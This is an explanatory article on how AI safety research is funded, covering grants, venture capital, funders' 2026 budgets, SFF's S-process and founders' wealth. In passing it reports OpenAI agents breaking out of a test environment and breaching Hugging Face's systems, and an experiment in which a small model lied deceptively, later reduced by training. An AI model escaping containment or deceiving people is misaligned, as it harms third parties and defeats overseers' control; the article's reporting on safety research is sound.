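# How AI safety research is funded: founders' wealth, venture capital and the funding gap

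## What kinds of money can pay for AI safety research?

AI safety research is work on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a trained model), evaluation (testing models for dangerous abilities or behaviour), security, and research on how governments and companies should govern AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the evidence, also covers newer lines of work such as scalable oversight, in which some AI systems supervise others, and AI control, the search for safeguards that hold even when a model works against them.

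Researchers work on AI safety in non-profit institutes such as Redwood Research, in universities, in government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, in start-ups, and inside the companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Those model-building companies pay for their own teams. Elsewhere, most of the money comes from a few people who grew rich by founding technology companies, and a growing part comes from investors who buy shares in safety start-ups. The same experiment could take place in any of these settings, but the funding terms vary a good deal.

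### Five sources of money

| Source | What the payer expects back | Who can stop the work | How long the money lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Progress on a charitable purpose, and reports | The funder, by not renewing | Often one to three years |
| Government contract | A specified service or result | The agency, or a legislature that cuts its budget | The term of the contract |
| Company budget | Safer products and fewer scandals | The company's executives | Until the next budget or reorganisation |
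| Customer revenue | A product that works | Customers, by leaving | As long as they keep buying |
| Venture capital | A share in a far more valuable company | Investors, by refusing to put in more | Commonly one to two years per round |

A grant is money that a funder gives for a charitable purpose without taking ownership or asking for repayment, but the funder can still have influence over the recipient. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a non-profit. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) states that the grant "is not an investment" and that the funder held no shares. Yet its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, was to join OpenAI's board and help oversee its safety work, and the funder would conduct a full review before any renewal. The funder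 called this structure unusual, and most grantees don't have to give their funder a board seat, but all of them face a decision about renewal. Even the very large grants of 2026 run for short periods. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes more than $70 million for Redwood Research over two years and $68 million over three for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress.

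Governments use contracts to buy a defined piece of work, such as testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks. US federal agencies can normally end a contract early for their own convenience. Public money also comes as grants, which can include private money. The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for safety research across 2023 and 2024, of which $5 million came from Open Philanthropy, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey last updated in January 2025.

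Company budgets are harder to see from outside. The same survey estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the start-up Conjecture together spent about $32 million a year on safety research, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The estimate multiplied the size of each safety team by average pay, then doubled the result to cover overheads. The figure is now out of date, and the survey described it as conservative even then, because companies probably spend much more on computing than non-profits do.

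Customer revenue comes from selling something, such as software that watches a bank's AI agents for suspicious behaviour. In *AI Safety Needs Startups*, Landes and Mawby (2026) call revenue "a reality check". They argue that grant-funded researchers can work on the wrong problem for years as long as they persuade grantmakers and colleagues of its worth, while a company with no buyers soon discovers its mistake. Both have a stake in this, since Landes helped start a programme for new safety companies and Mawby is building one. Their point about feedback still seems right, but sales measure the value of safety to the buyer, who is often not the person at risk.

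Venture capital funds collect money from institutions such as pension funds and university endowments and use it to buy equity in young companies. Equity means ownership shares, which carry votes and a claim on the company's value. The funds expect many of these companies to fail, so a few must become very valuable to make up for the rest. The gains stay on paper until an exit, the sale or stock-market listing that lets early investors turn their equity into cash. A typical fund has about ten years to return money to its backers, so even an investor who cares about a company's research eventually needs an exit.

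Founders who want to raise investment and pursue a mission can register a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Anthropic is one. Such a company can sell equity like any other, and how well the form protects its mission depends on legal details.

### One laboratory, two ways of paying for it

A hypothetical lab with ten staff could realistically need $5 million a year. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* used the tax returns of Redwood Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, to derive a rule of thumb that an employee costs an organisation about twice their gross salary. By that rule, $5 million covers ten people with average pay of $250,000. But total spending was 1.6 times wages at MIRI and 3.3 times at Redwood. At Redwood's ratio,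 the lab could pay its staff only about $150,000 each.

Suppose first that a foundation grants the lab $10 million for two years. The lab must make an honest attempt at the work it proposed and report how it spent the money. It doesn't have to repay the grant, and the foundation gets no voting rights. Unless the agreement says otherwise, the lab can publish everything it finds.

The money runs out after two years. If the foundation supplied the whole budget, its decision not to renew closes the lab, and the staff will start looking for other jobs well before then. Open Philanthropy also warned in 2017 that a grantee that depends on one funder is answerable mainly to that funder, whose feedback may distort the work because nobody else's views balance it. Many of the best grantees want only a minority of their money from any single source, according to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security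 Need More Funders* (2025). A new donor's dollar can therefore bring in roughly another dollar from the large funder, because it raises the amount the grantee is willing to accept.

Now suppose the lab sells shares. A non-profit has no owners and therefore no shares to sell, so the lab must first become a company. Theorem, which develops tools for proving that computer code is correct, made that move: it began as a research non-profit and is now a start-up with backing from Y Combinator, an investor in very young companies. Our lab's investors pay $10 million for 20% of the company. The price implies a value for the whole of

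$10 million ÷ 0.20 = $50 million,

which includes the new cash. The founders and staff keep the other 80%.

The lab doesn't have to repay the $10 million, but the investors get a fifth of the votes and, if somebody buys the company, a fifth of the proceeds. Investors usually also ask for a board seat and a veto over certain decisions, such as a sale. A fifth of a $500 million sale is $100 million, but a fifth of a $30 million sale is $6 million, less than the investors put in. Venture investors therefore commonly hold preferred shares, which in the smaller sale would entitle them to take their original $10 million first, leaving $20 million for the founders and staff.

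The investors' money also runs out after two years, because the lab still spends $5 million a year. By then it needs customers who pay that much, or a second sale of shares. Each further sale of 20% shrinks every existing holding by a fifth. The founders and staff hold 80% after the first sale, 64% after the second and about 51% after the third, then lose their majority when a fourth leaves them with 41%. The lab can approach many investors, so it depends less on one person's opinion than a grantee with a single donor does, but all those investors will ask how the research leads to an exit.

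### Why markets pay too little for safety

Some safety research is hard to fund because most of its value goes to people who will never pay the lab. Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be excluded, as with a stable climate. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) argues that markets may supply too little AI safety because a company bears the whole cost of its safety measures but cannot capture all of their benefit.

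In a hypothetical case, a research project costs $5 million, and its published result would save each of ten AI companies $1 million in avoided failures and spare the general public $40 million in harm. The total benefit is $50 million, ten times the cost, but no single company would spend $5 million to save $1 million. Together the ten companies would save $10 million, enough to justify the project, but each does best by free-riding, which means letting the other nine pay and reading the paper for free. Even if the companies agreed to share the cost, they would turn down the project if it cost more than $10 million, because the $40 million in harm would fall on other people.

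The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a real example of harm to outsiders, in which someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent. The product's price does not reflect the harm to the victim. Competition also discourages caution, since a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival.

Competition can also increase spending on safety, at least for everyday errors. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which one company provides a language model to several rival firms, such as travel agencies, that use it to serve customers. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each firm over the fee for access. The firms add their own safety training and compete. Accidents, such as a chatbot's bad legal advice about a cancelled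 booking, cost the firms money. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals, so the firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. The provider, however, may spend too little, because its spending makes every firm's service safer but it recovers only part of that gain through fees.

The model leaves out catastrophic risks and counts harm to strangers only when a firm loses reputation or pays a penalty, so the shortfall is probably larger for the dangers that most worry safety researchers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that how AI firms choose to make money may raise or lower their customers' demand for safety.

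Markets do pay for some safety research, because companies have good reason to fund work that also improves their products. Blomquist and colleagues note that safety and capability are often entangled. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes the model both less offensive and more useful. Work without commercial benefits depends on other funders. Coefficient Giving observes that there is often little commercial incentive to produce public data on AI progress, and Epoch AI has relied on grants to do it.

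A start-up can escape free-riding by keeping its methods secret or selling access to them. The research then becomes what economists call a club good, which many people can use at once but only if they pay. People who do not pay go without, so society loses some of the benefit. Landes and Mawby reply that the real choice is between research that stays hidden inside companies and research that never happens. Their argument holds only if companies bring new people and money into the field, which Landes and Mawby state as an assumption. If the start-up hires staff away from non-profits that would have published the same work, the public is worse off.

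### A short history, 2000 to 2021

Private donors funded AI safety research before governments did, although government spending is the usual remedy for an undersupplied public good. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. It originally aimed to speed up AI development, but Yudkowsky came to see the technology as dangerous, and from 2005 the institute concentrated on the risks. Large donors were rare in that decade, and small donors covered a substantial part of the institute's budget, according to *Opportunities for individual donors in AI safety*. The institute became MIRI in 2013.

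In 2014, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford still did almost all the work in the field, and together they spent $1.75 million. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates total spending at $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. These figures cover only organisations that explicitly worked on existential risk from superintelligent machines, and the industry portion uses a loose guess of $300,000 per researcher. Some of the growth came from several researchers leaving MIRI and the Oxford institute for DeepMind and OpenAI, where it cost more to employ them.

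The first large grant round came in 2015. In January the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose founders include Jaan Tallinn of Skype, published an open letter calling for research to keep AI beneficial. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, responded by promising $10 million. On 1 July the institute announced about $7 million for 37 research teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Open Philanthropy had added $1,186,000 to fund more of the proposals (GiveWell, 2015, *Future of Life Institute grant*).

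This round shows why funding figures should be labeled as pledges, commitments or disbursements. Musk's $10 million was a pledge, or a promise to give. The $7 million was a commitment, meaning approved grants. Disbursement, the payment itself, came later, and *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* assumes that the teams spent nothing in 2015 and 37% of their grants in 2016. Adding the pledge to the grants would count most of the grant money twice.

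Open Philanthropy soon became the field's main funder. Its money came chiefly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Karnofsky had known of the worry about AI since around 2007 and was sceptical at first, but later came to share it, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected* (2019). In 2016 Open Philanthropy estimated at least a 10% chance that AI with effects as large as the Industrial Revolution's would be developed within 20 years. Because so few people worked in the field, it mainly funded academic research, new institutes and training, according to Berger and Oehlsen's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. The 2017 grant to OpenAI was unusual in both size and structure. At $10 million a year, it exceeded the entire field's estimated spending in 2016, although most of OpenAI's work at the time went into making AI more capable.

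Much smaller grants have sometimes mattered more than expected. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a side project by students connected with Stanford, whose first cohort had five fellows. The project grew into MATS, a training programme that now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 fellows each and reports that over 80% of its alumni work in AI safety and security (Coefficient Giving, *2025 Letter from the CEO*, 2026).

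Other technology founders also gave money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which relies mainly on Tallinn's money, began making grants in 2019. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave MIRI several million dollars' worth of ether. The same year, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which raised its money from investors and brought venture capital into the field on a scale no donor had matched.

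## Who pays for non-profit safety research now, and how are grants decided?

Donors' spending on AI safety has also grown quickly in the past two years, mostly because of one funder. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training programmes, events and other work that brings people into the field). It committed $351 million in 2025, and in September 2026 it expected to commit more than $1 billion by the end of the year. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

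Several other funders now give tens of millions of dollars a year. Manifund, a website where researchers post proposals and donors choose which to fund, keeps a regularly updated list of funders, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The table below uses its figures for 1 November 2026. The figures cover governance research and fieldbuilding as well as technical work, and many are estimates.

### The main funders in November 2026

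| Funder | 2025 giving | Expected in 2026 | Source of the money | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna (Facebook) | Planned commitments |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Its stake in OpenAI | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Wealthy donors whom it advises | An earlier target |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Existing funds of a Swiss non-profit | Upper limit for all its causes |
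| Astralis Foundation | No annual figure | $100m | More than a dozen donors | Target; over $60m raised by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35m | $64m | Jaan Tallinn (Skype), joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | Main-round recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Tallinn, Moskovitz and smaller funders | Expected first-round grants |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | About $15m | $40m | Several donors | Private communication to Manifund |
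| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Eric Schmidt (Google) and Wendy Schmidt | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | Almost $0 | $11m | Coefficient Giving and others | Projection from grants to 1 November |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | About $10m | Jan Beckers, a German technology investor | Share of €50m over three to seven years |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m | Donors on its website | Projection from donations to 1 November |
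| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2m | $4m | Public donations | Mostly the remaining money of its predecessor |

The 2026 column mixes targets, approved grants and money that has already reached recipients. Longview's $200 million, for example, comes from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. Longview now predicts only that 2026 will be "substantially bigger" than 2025. Macroscopic's $100 million also has to cover animal welfare and other causes.

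The rows also overlap. Moskovitz's money appears in at least three of them, and BlueDot, which trains newcomers to the field, received a three-year, $25.6 million grant from Coefficient in 2025. Manifund thinks the double counting doesn't change the overall picture much, which seems right because Coefficient's figure exceeds all the other rows combined in both years.

Coefficient's $409 million total for 2025 combines two public grant lists, one for AI and one for catastrophic risks in general, while the $351 million total covers only certain kinds of AI work. The lists also omit some grants, including the largest of 2026. In TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026), Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, puts its giving across all causes at $2 billion for 2026, with about half going to global health charities. That leaves roughly $1 billion for everything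 else, which is less than its combined plans for AI and biosecurity. Timing may explain part of the difference, since a three-year grant counts in full as a commitment on the day it is approved.

The figure for the OpenAI Foundation is the least certain. The foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, made its first grants to community organisations rather than to safety research. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026) describes $40.5 million for 208 of these organisations across the United States in December 2025. In June 2026 the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which covers model safety but also biological and cyber defence and AI's effects on young people. By November it had still not published a list of recipients. According to a late September report in Inside Philanthropy, cited by Manifund,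 the foundation had announced $815 million across all its programmes and approved over $750 million in grant agreements, but had paid out just under $200 million.

### Investigation by a grantmaker

Most of the money in the table goes to projects chosen by a funder's own staff. At Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker who specialises in one part of the field looks for promising teams or for useful work that no team is doing. The grantmaker talks to the people involved, studies their plan and budget, and may encourage a strong team to ask for more money, for instance to buy computing time or pay higher salaries. If persuaded, the grantmaker recommends how much to give and for how long. According to Coefficient, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one other person.

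Grant decisions can be very quick. Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, wanted to set up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient approved an initial $10 million 12 days after the first conversation.

The same method produces the field's largest grants. Coefficient's biggest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will do alignment research. Redwood Research received more than $70 million, after a grant of $36.6 million in November 2025. Epoch AI received $68 million, more than twice what Coefficient gave it in the previous four years, and is using the money to roughly triple its capacity. Most of Coefficient's grants above $20 million for catastrophic risks date from 2026.

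Such a grant can pay for work like Redwood's investigation at OpenAI. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in Redwood and METR, another non-profit, to investigate. TNW reports that Redwood's chief scientist worked on OpenAI's premises for six days with two METR researchers. Redwood could send him at short notice because its budget did not depend on finding a client for the work.

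Two people can approve a grant faster than a committee, but they are more likely to miss a flaw and can only fund teams they have heard of. Other large funders are also hard to approach. Macroscopic doesn't reply to most proposals, Astralis takes no unsolicited requests, and the OpenAI Foundation has no application route for safety work. The six funders in the table that accept general applications expect to give about $142 million in 2026, roughly a seventh of Coefficient's figure, and some of that money is counted twice.

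Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) is a call for founders of new safety organisations, with a list of initiatives that Coefficient would like to see. Funding starts at $200,000 for an early idea and can exceed $200 million for an organisation that is ready to grow. Founders can submit an idea at any time, although Coefficient may close the call if it receives too many submissions.

### Open calls

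In an open call, or request for proposals, the funder announces the kind of work it wants to fund, a range of grant sizes and a deadline. Staff discard applications that do not fit, and reviewers assess the rest. The funder may then ask shortlisted applicants for fuller proposals before it chooses.

The Alignment Project, a British government fund for alignment research, went through all of these steps. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which runs the fund, received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 proposals for full applications and has announced 60 grantees. An open call like this reaches people that grantmakers in London or San Francisco would not have met.

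Applying for grants also takes a lot of time. In summer 2026 grantmaking.ai, an initiative hosted by Manifund, offered $1 million from a single donor, Anton Makiievskyi. Manifund published the reviewers' names in advance, set a priority deadline of 13 July and promised decisions by 28 July. Successful applicants had to post public updates every quarter. Of 581 applications, 143 failed the first screening, 91 won a reviewer's endorsement and 33 received money, at an average of about $30,000. If each applicant had spent five hours on the form, the total would have been about 2,900 hours, well over a year of full-time work for one person.

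Large calls for proposals can also be too slow for researchers who need a salary by a fixed date. Schmidt Sciences closed two calls in May 2026, one on trustworthy AI and one on interpretability, and planned to decide in the summer. By 1 November it had announced no awards from either.

BlueDot can review applications for its rapid grants briefly because the grants are small, so a weak choice matters less. They go up to $20,000, the form takes about 15 minutes and the average decision takes five days. By November 2026 it had made 1,181 rapid grants, averaging just under $3,000. People moving into safety work full-time fill in a longer form for larger grants, which have averaged about $59,000.

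### Regranting

In regranting, a donor picks a person, called a regrantor, to give away a set budget. The regrantor finds projects, often through personal contacts, and decides alone how much to give each one. An organisation such as Manifund then handles the payment. Marcus Abramovitch, a trader and donor, leads a $500,000 regranting fund on Manifund. Most of its grants are between $25,000 and $150,000, and he aims to decide within a week.

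A regrantor may already know things that an outside reviewer would need weeks to learn. But regrantors can favour their friends, or people who think as they do, and they can make a grant without anyone else's agreement.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses regranting on a larger scale, as the first stage of a slower process. Around 40 "speculators" each have roughly $400,000 to $500,000 to give out in fast "Speculation Grants". Their combined budget is about $20 million, up from $4 million when the programme began. Most recipients get the money within a month of approval. Under SFF's rules, applicants also normally need a Speculation Grant to enter the main funding round, which takes six to eight months. More than 95% of the applications that evaluators considered in past rounds had one.

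The main round then acts as a partial check on the speculators. If the evaluators recommend more than the speculator gave, SFF pays the difference, but if they recommend less, the recipient still keeps the full grant. In 2025 speculators had already paid out $6.74 million to organisations in the round, of which $0.59 million (about 9%) exceeded what the evaluators later recommended. That excess is fairly small, but the test is a generous one because the evaluators knew about the earlier grants and may have taken them as a good sign.

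### The S-process

SFF's main round relies on the S-process, a method for combining several people's judgement without making them agree. The "S" stands for simulation, since evaluators and funders can try out different choices and see where the money would go. SFF calls its evaluators recommenders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes the procedure roughly like this:

1. For each project they assess, evaluators state how much good a further dollar would do, depending on how much the project already has. This is the project's marginal value function, and it normally falls as the project gets more money.
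2. An algorithm goes round the evaluators in turn. On each turn it gives a little money to whichever project that evaluator values most at that moment.
3. The evaluators compare results, vote on which disagreements to discuss and revise their numbers. The algorithm runs again.
4. The funder states in a similar way how much it values a further dollar in each evaluator's hands, and can adjust the final amounts.

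An evaluator doesn't have to write down a value for every dollar. It is enough to choose the value of the first dollar, *v*, and the amount *m* at which more money would be useless. If the value falls in a straight line between the two, a further dollar for a project that already has *x* dollars is worth

*v* × (1 − *x*/*m*).

Evaluators can also bend the line if, for example, a project needs a minimum sum before it can do anything. The units don't matter, because the algorithm would make the same choices on an evaluator's turns if they doubled all their numbers.

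Suppose two evaluators, Ana and Ben, have $600,000 to divide between a research lab, a policy institute and a training course. To keep things simple, the algorithm hands out $100,000 at a time. The evaluators give these values to each successive $100,000:

| Evaluator and project | First $100,000 | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: lab | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Ana: institute | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Ana: course | 0 | 0 | 0 |
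| Ben: lab | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Ben: institute | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Ben: course | 7 | 6 | 3 |

Ana goes first, and her $100,000 goes to the lab, where she values it at 10. Ben also likes the lab best, but he values a second $100,000 there at only 5, so his money goes to the course, where he values it at 7. On the next turns, Ana's money goes to the lab again, at a value of 7, and Ben's goes to the course again, at 6. Ana now values another $100,000 for the lab at 4 and a first $100,000 for the institute at 5, so her money goes to the institute. Ben's last $100,000 goes to the course because he values it at 3 there and at 2 for either the lab or the institute.

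The course receives the most, $300,000, even though Ana thought it worthless. The lab receives $200,000 and the institute $100,000. If the algorithm had averaged the two sets of numbers and funded the highest averages, the lab would have received $300,000 and the course $200,000. SFF designed the process to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that everybody mildly likes. This helps unusual ideas, but it also means that one person's mistake can get a bad project funded.

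A funder who trusts one evaluator more can change the split by giving that evaluator more turns. If the six turns go Ana, Ben, Ana, Ana, Ben, Ana, the lab gets $300,000, the course $200,000 and the institute $100,000.

Ben gave the lab his highest score but none of his money, because Ana had already paid for the part he valued most. Ana might therefore be tempted to free-ride by hiding her enthusiasm for the lab, letting Ben pay for it and spending her own share on the institute. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has been an evaluator in four SFF rounds, thinks this problem is manageable. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), he agrees with the platform's founder that evaluators can game the method a little, but that their colleagues would notice. That protection depends on a small group whose members read one another's reasoning.

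The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommends grants both to projects favoured by a few evaluators and to projects that many evaluators support. In 2025 it added a simulated evaluator that uses the average of everyone's functions, so that projects with broad support would also get something. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) breaks down each recommendation by source. MIRI received a recommendation of $1,607,000, of which $1,561,000 came from one group of three evaluators and nothing from the average. FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies how AI systems fail, received a recommendation of $919,000, almost three-quarters of it from the average.

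Each evaluator's functions extend beyond the actual budget, so SFF can also calculate where extra money would go, which a new donor could not learn from a list of past grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reports that another $5 million would add $220,000 for METR, while another $15 million would add $1.21 million. SecureBio, which works on biological threats, would get $780,000 from the smaller sum and only $950,000 from the larger one. The evaluators evidently thought METR could use much more money after SecureBio's most urgent needs were covered.

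When SFF announced $34.33 million in recommended grants in 2025, it had paid $6.15 million, all in Speculation Grants. Another $18.47 million awaited payment, and the remaining $9.71 million was in matching pledges, which SFF pays only if the recipient raises money from other donors.

The process came under strain in 2026. In the main round, SFF recommended $63.13 million for 115 grants, $34.10 million from Tallinn and $29.03 million from Moskovitz, after expecting $14 million to $28 million. Mowshowitz reports that evaluators were supposed to spend about 30 hours on more than 200 applications. That is an average of about nine minutes per application. He spent much longer and still felt short of time. Ethan Ashkie, who heads the company that administers the rounds, acknowledged that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. He also said his company had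 not processed some applications that evaluators wanted to fund.

### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka announced in July 2026, opens a version of the S-process to any sufficiently large donor whom its organisers trust. Donors can see the applications and most of the evaluations before they commit money. They then rank evaluators, projects or both. A donor who brings a trusted evaluator may need only a few hours for a round.

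When two donors want to fund the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one has $3 million to give and the other $1 million, and both want a lab to have at least $200,000. The first pays $150,000 and the second $50,000. If only the second donor thinks the lab should have $300,000, that donor pays the last $100,000 alone.

Habryka also tried to fix some of SFF's problems by letting evaluators ignore applications outside their expertise and by not requiring applicants to get a Speculation Grant first. Donors can give selected people a budget for immediate grants. If other evaluators fund the same project in the next round, the first dollars they award refill that budget.

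The platform adds 5% to each grant and gives two of those five percentage points to the evaluator whose advice the donor followed, so an evaluator who directs $5 million would earn $100,000. This could attract better evaluators and pay for more careful work. But it also rewards evaluators for persuading donors to give more through them, which is a different skill from choosing good grants.

Habryka initially expected $15 million to $25 million for the opening round, but by November the forecast had risen to about $45 million. Lightcone Commons has since announced that the donors have decided on the grants. Some of the money came from the Long-Term Future Fund, an older source of small grants that closed in August and passed its remaining applicants to the new platform.

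### One recipient's budget: FAR.AI

A research organisation usually has to deal with several of these methods at once. FAR.AI, for example, secured more than $30 million in commitments during 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its main supporters were Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, and the AI Safety Fund, which large AI companies helped to set up. FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, start a technical governance team, train at least 20 fellows annually, and hold three international workshops a year instead of two.

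These funders attach different conditions. SFF's $919,000 was for general support, so FAR.AI could choose to spend it on rent or salaries. But only $200,000 came as a Speculation Grant, and the other $719,000 was a matching pledge. If SFF matched donations one to one, FAR.AI would need $719,000 from other donors to collect the full pledge. If SFF paid two dollars for every outside dollar, about $360,000 would be enough. Applicants who accept matching terms get a boost in SFF's algorithm, which counts the outside money as part of the benefit.

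The AI Safety Fund, by contrast, paid FAR.AI for one project, on the gap between the safety of large language models and the abilities of people who attack them, so FAR.AI can't easily use that money to hire a governance researcher.

FAR.AI says the variety of its supporters gives it independence and resilience. The announcement has no breakdown by funder, but other figures allow a rough guess. SFF's full recommendation is about 3% of the $30 million. The AI Safety Fund's latest grants averaged around $450,000, and those in Schmidt Sciences' 2025 programme around $370,000. If FAR.AI received typical amounts from those two, they and SFF together supplied less than $2 million. Coefficient probably provided most of the rest, so FAR.AI may depend heavily on one funder despite listing five.

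### Government and company programmes

Governments contribute less than the largest donors, but they can bring in partners who would not normally fund each other's work. The British Alignment Project has pooled over £27 million from public bodies, charities and companies. OpenAI put in £5.6 million, and other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Schmidt Sciences, AISTOF and the Australian government. UK AISI intends the money to cover researchers' time and computing. A company that pays into the pool supports research that its competitors can also use, which slightly reduces free-riding.

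In the United States, the military research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation jointly run AI Forge, with help from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. AI Forge funds university-led research on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance, meaning evidence that a system will behave as intended. Its second call, which stopped accepting initial summaries on 6 November 2026, offers one-year awards of about $1.5 million. That is a large sum for a university group, but doctoral students need several years of support, so a group would need other money to keep the people it hired.

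Companies also give computing time. On 13 October 2026 Nvidia, the chipmaker, pledged computing worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Spread evenly, that is $50 million a year, more than SFF gave in 2025. Computing time may be as useful as cash for experiments on large models, but it can't pay salaries, and its dollar value depends on the price assigned to Nvidia's own products.

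The AI companies' main joint grant programme, the AI Safety Fund, has been much smaller. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in late 2023 with philanthropic partners including Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences, and together they provided just over $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names 11 recipients, chosen from more than 100 proposals, who share over $5 million. The forum, the four companies' industry body, took over the fund after its first administrator began to close down in 2025, and plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects. By November 2026 it had announced no new grants that year. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed roughly 35 times what the companies and their partners had put into the fund since it began.

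## How does a founder's wealth become a research budget?

Most of the money behind these grants began as shares in a technology company, and a laboratory can't pay salaries in shares. Founder wealth means money or shares that a person owns because they founded a company or invested in it early. It reaches safety research by three main routes. Some founders give away a fortune they made in an older business, such as social media. Founders and employees of AI companies donate shares in those companies. A few founders take no investor money and spend part of their firm's profit on research themselves.

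AI shares are now worth far more on paper than the other two sources, but so far they have funded much less independent safety research than Facebook shares have.

### Fortunes made elsewhere

Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, started the foundation Good Ventures in 2011, a year before Facebook listed on the stock market. Coefficient Giving, which grew out of the foundation's work, has directed more than $8 billion across all causes since 2014, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026).

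The couple decide how much of their fortune to release, and Coefficient's staff work out where it should go. If the couple decide to spend faster, a field's budget can therefore double even if its projects are no better than before. Expectations about other donors also affect budgets. In July 2026 Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more money for such work in future. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said it might grow a lot for similar reasons. An existing donor has less reason to save for later years if new donors are about to arrive, so AI founders' wealth may already be raising charitable budgets before they have given much of it away.

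Jaan Tallinn made his first fortune from Skype, which eBay bought in 2005. He gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which has organised about $216 million in gifts and grants since 2019. SFF has no large endowment of its own, so applicants depend on how much its funders decide to put into each round.

Both fortunes now have some connection to AI, since Tallinn and Moskovitz were early investors in Anthropic. Pollard reports that in 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake to a non-profit they have not named, so that they would not profit personally.

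A donor can also announce funding for AI safety that never arrives. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once said it was giving $20 million a year to the field. Manifund found that this seems not to have happened, and the figure is no longer on the foundation's website. An organisation that had hired staff because of the announcement would have had no claim on the money.

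### A firm that spends its own profits

AE Studio, a software consultancy in Los Angeles, funds much of its research with part of the profit from designing and writing software for clients, rather than with money from donors or investors. Judd Rosenblatt founded the company in 2016 and grew it to more than 100 staff without venture capital. The company first researched brain-computer interfaces, devices that read signals from the brain, hoping they would make people better at solving hard problems. In December 2023 it announced that it was putting more effort into AI alignment because it had come to expect powerful AI sooner.

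The company looks for what it calls neglected approaches, ideas that may well fail but that few other people are testing. In one of these, self-other overlap, researchers train a model so that its internal activity when it processes a statement about itself looks more like its activity for a similar statement about somebody else. They hope this will make the model less likely to deceive people. In a 2024 experiment, a small language model could protect a valuable object by lying to a burglar about its location. The training cut the share of deceptive answers from 73.6% to 17.2%. One artificial scenario is weak evidence about deception in general, but the result was interesting enough to justify more tests. The researchers didn't need a grantmaker's approval to try the idea.

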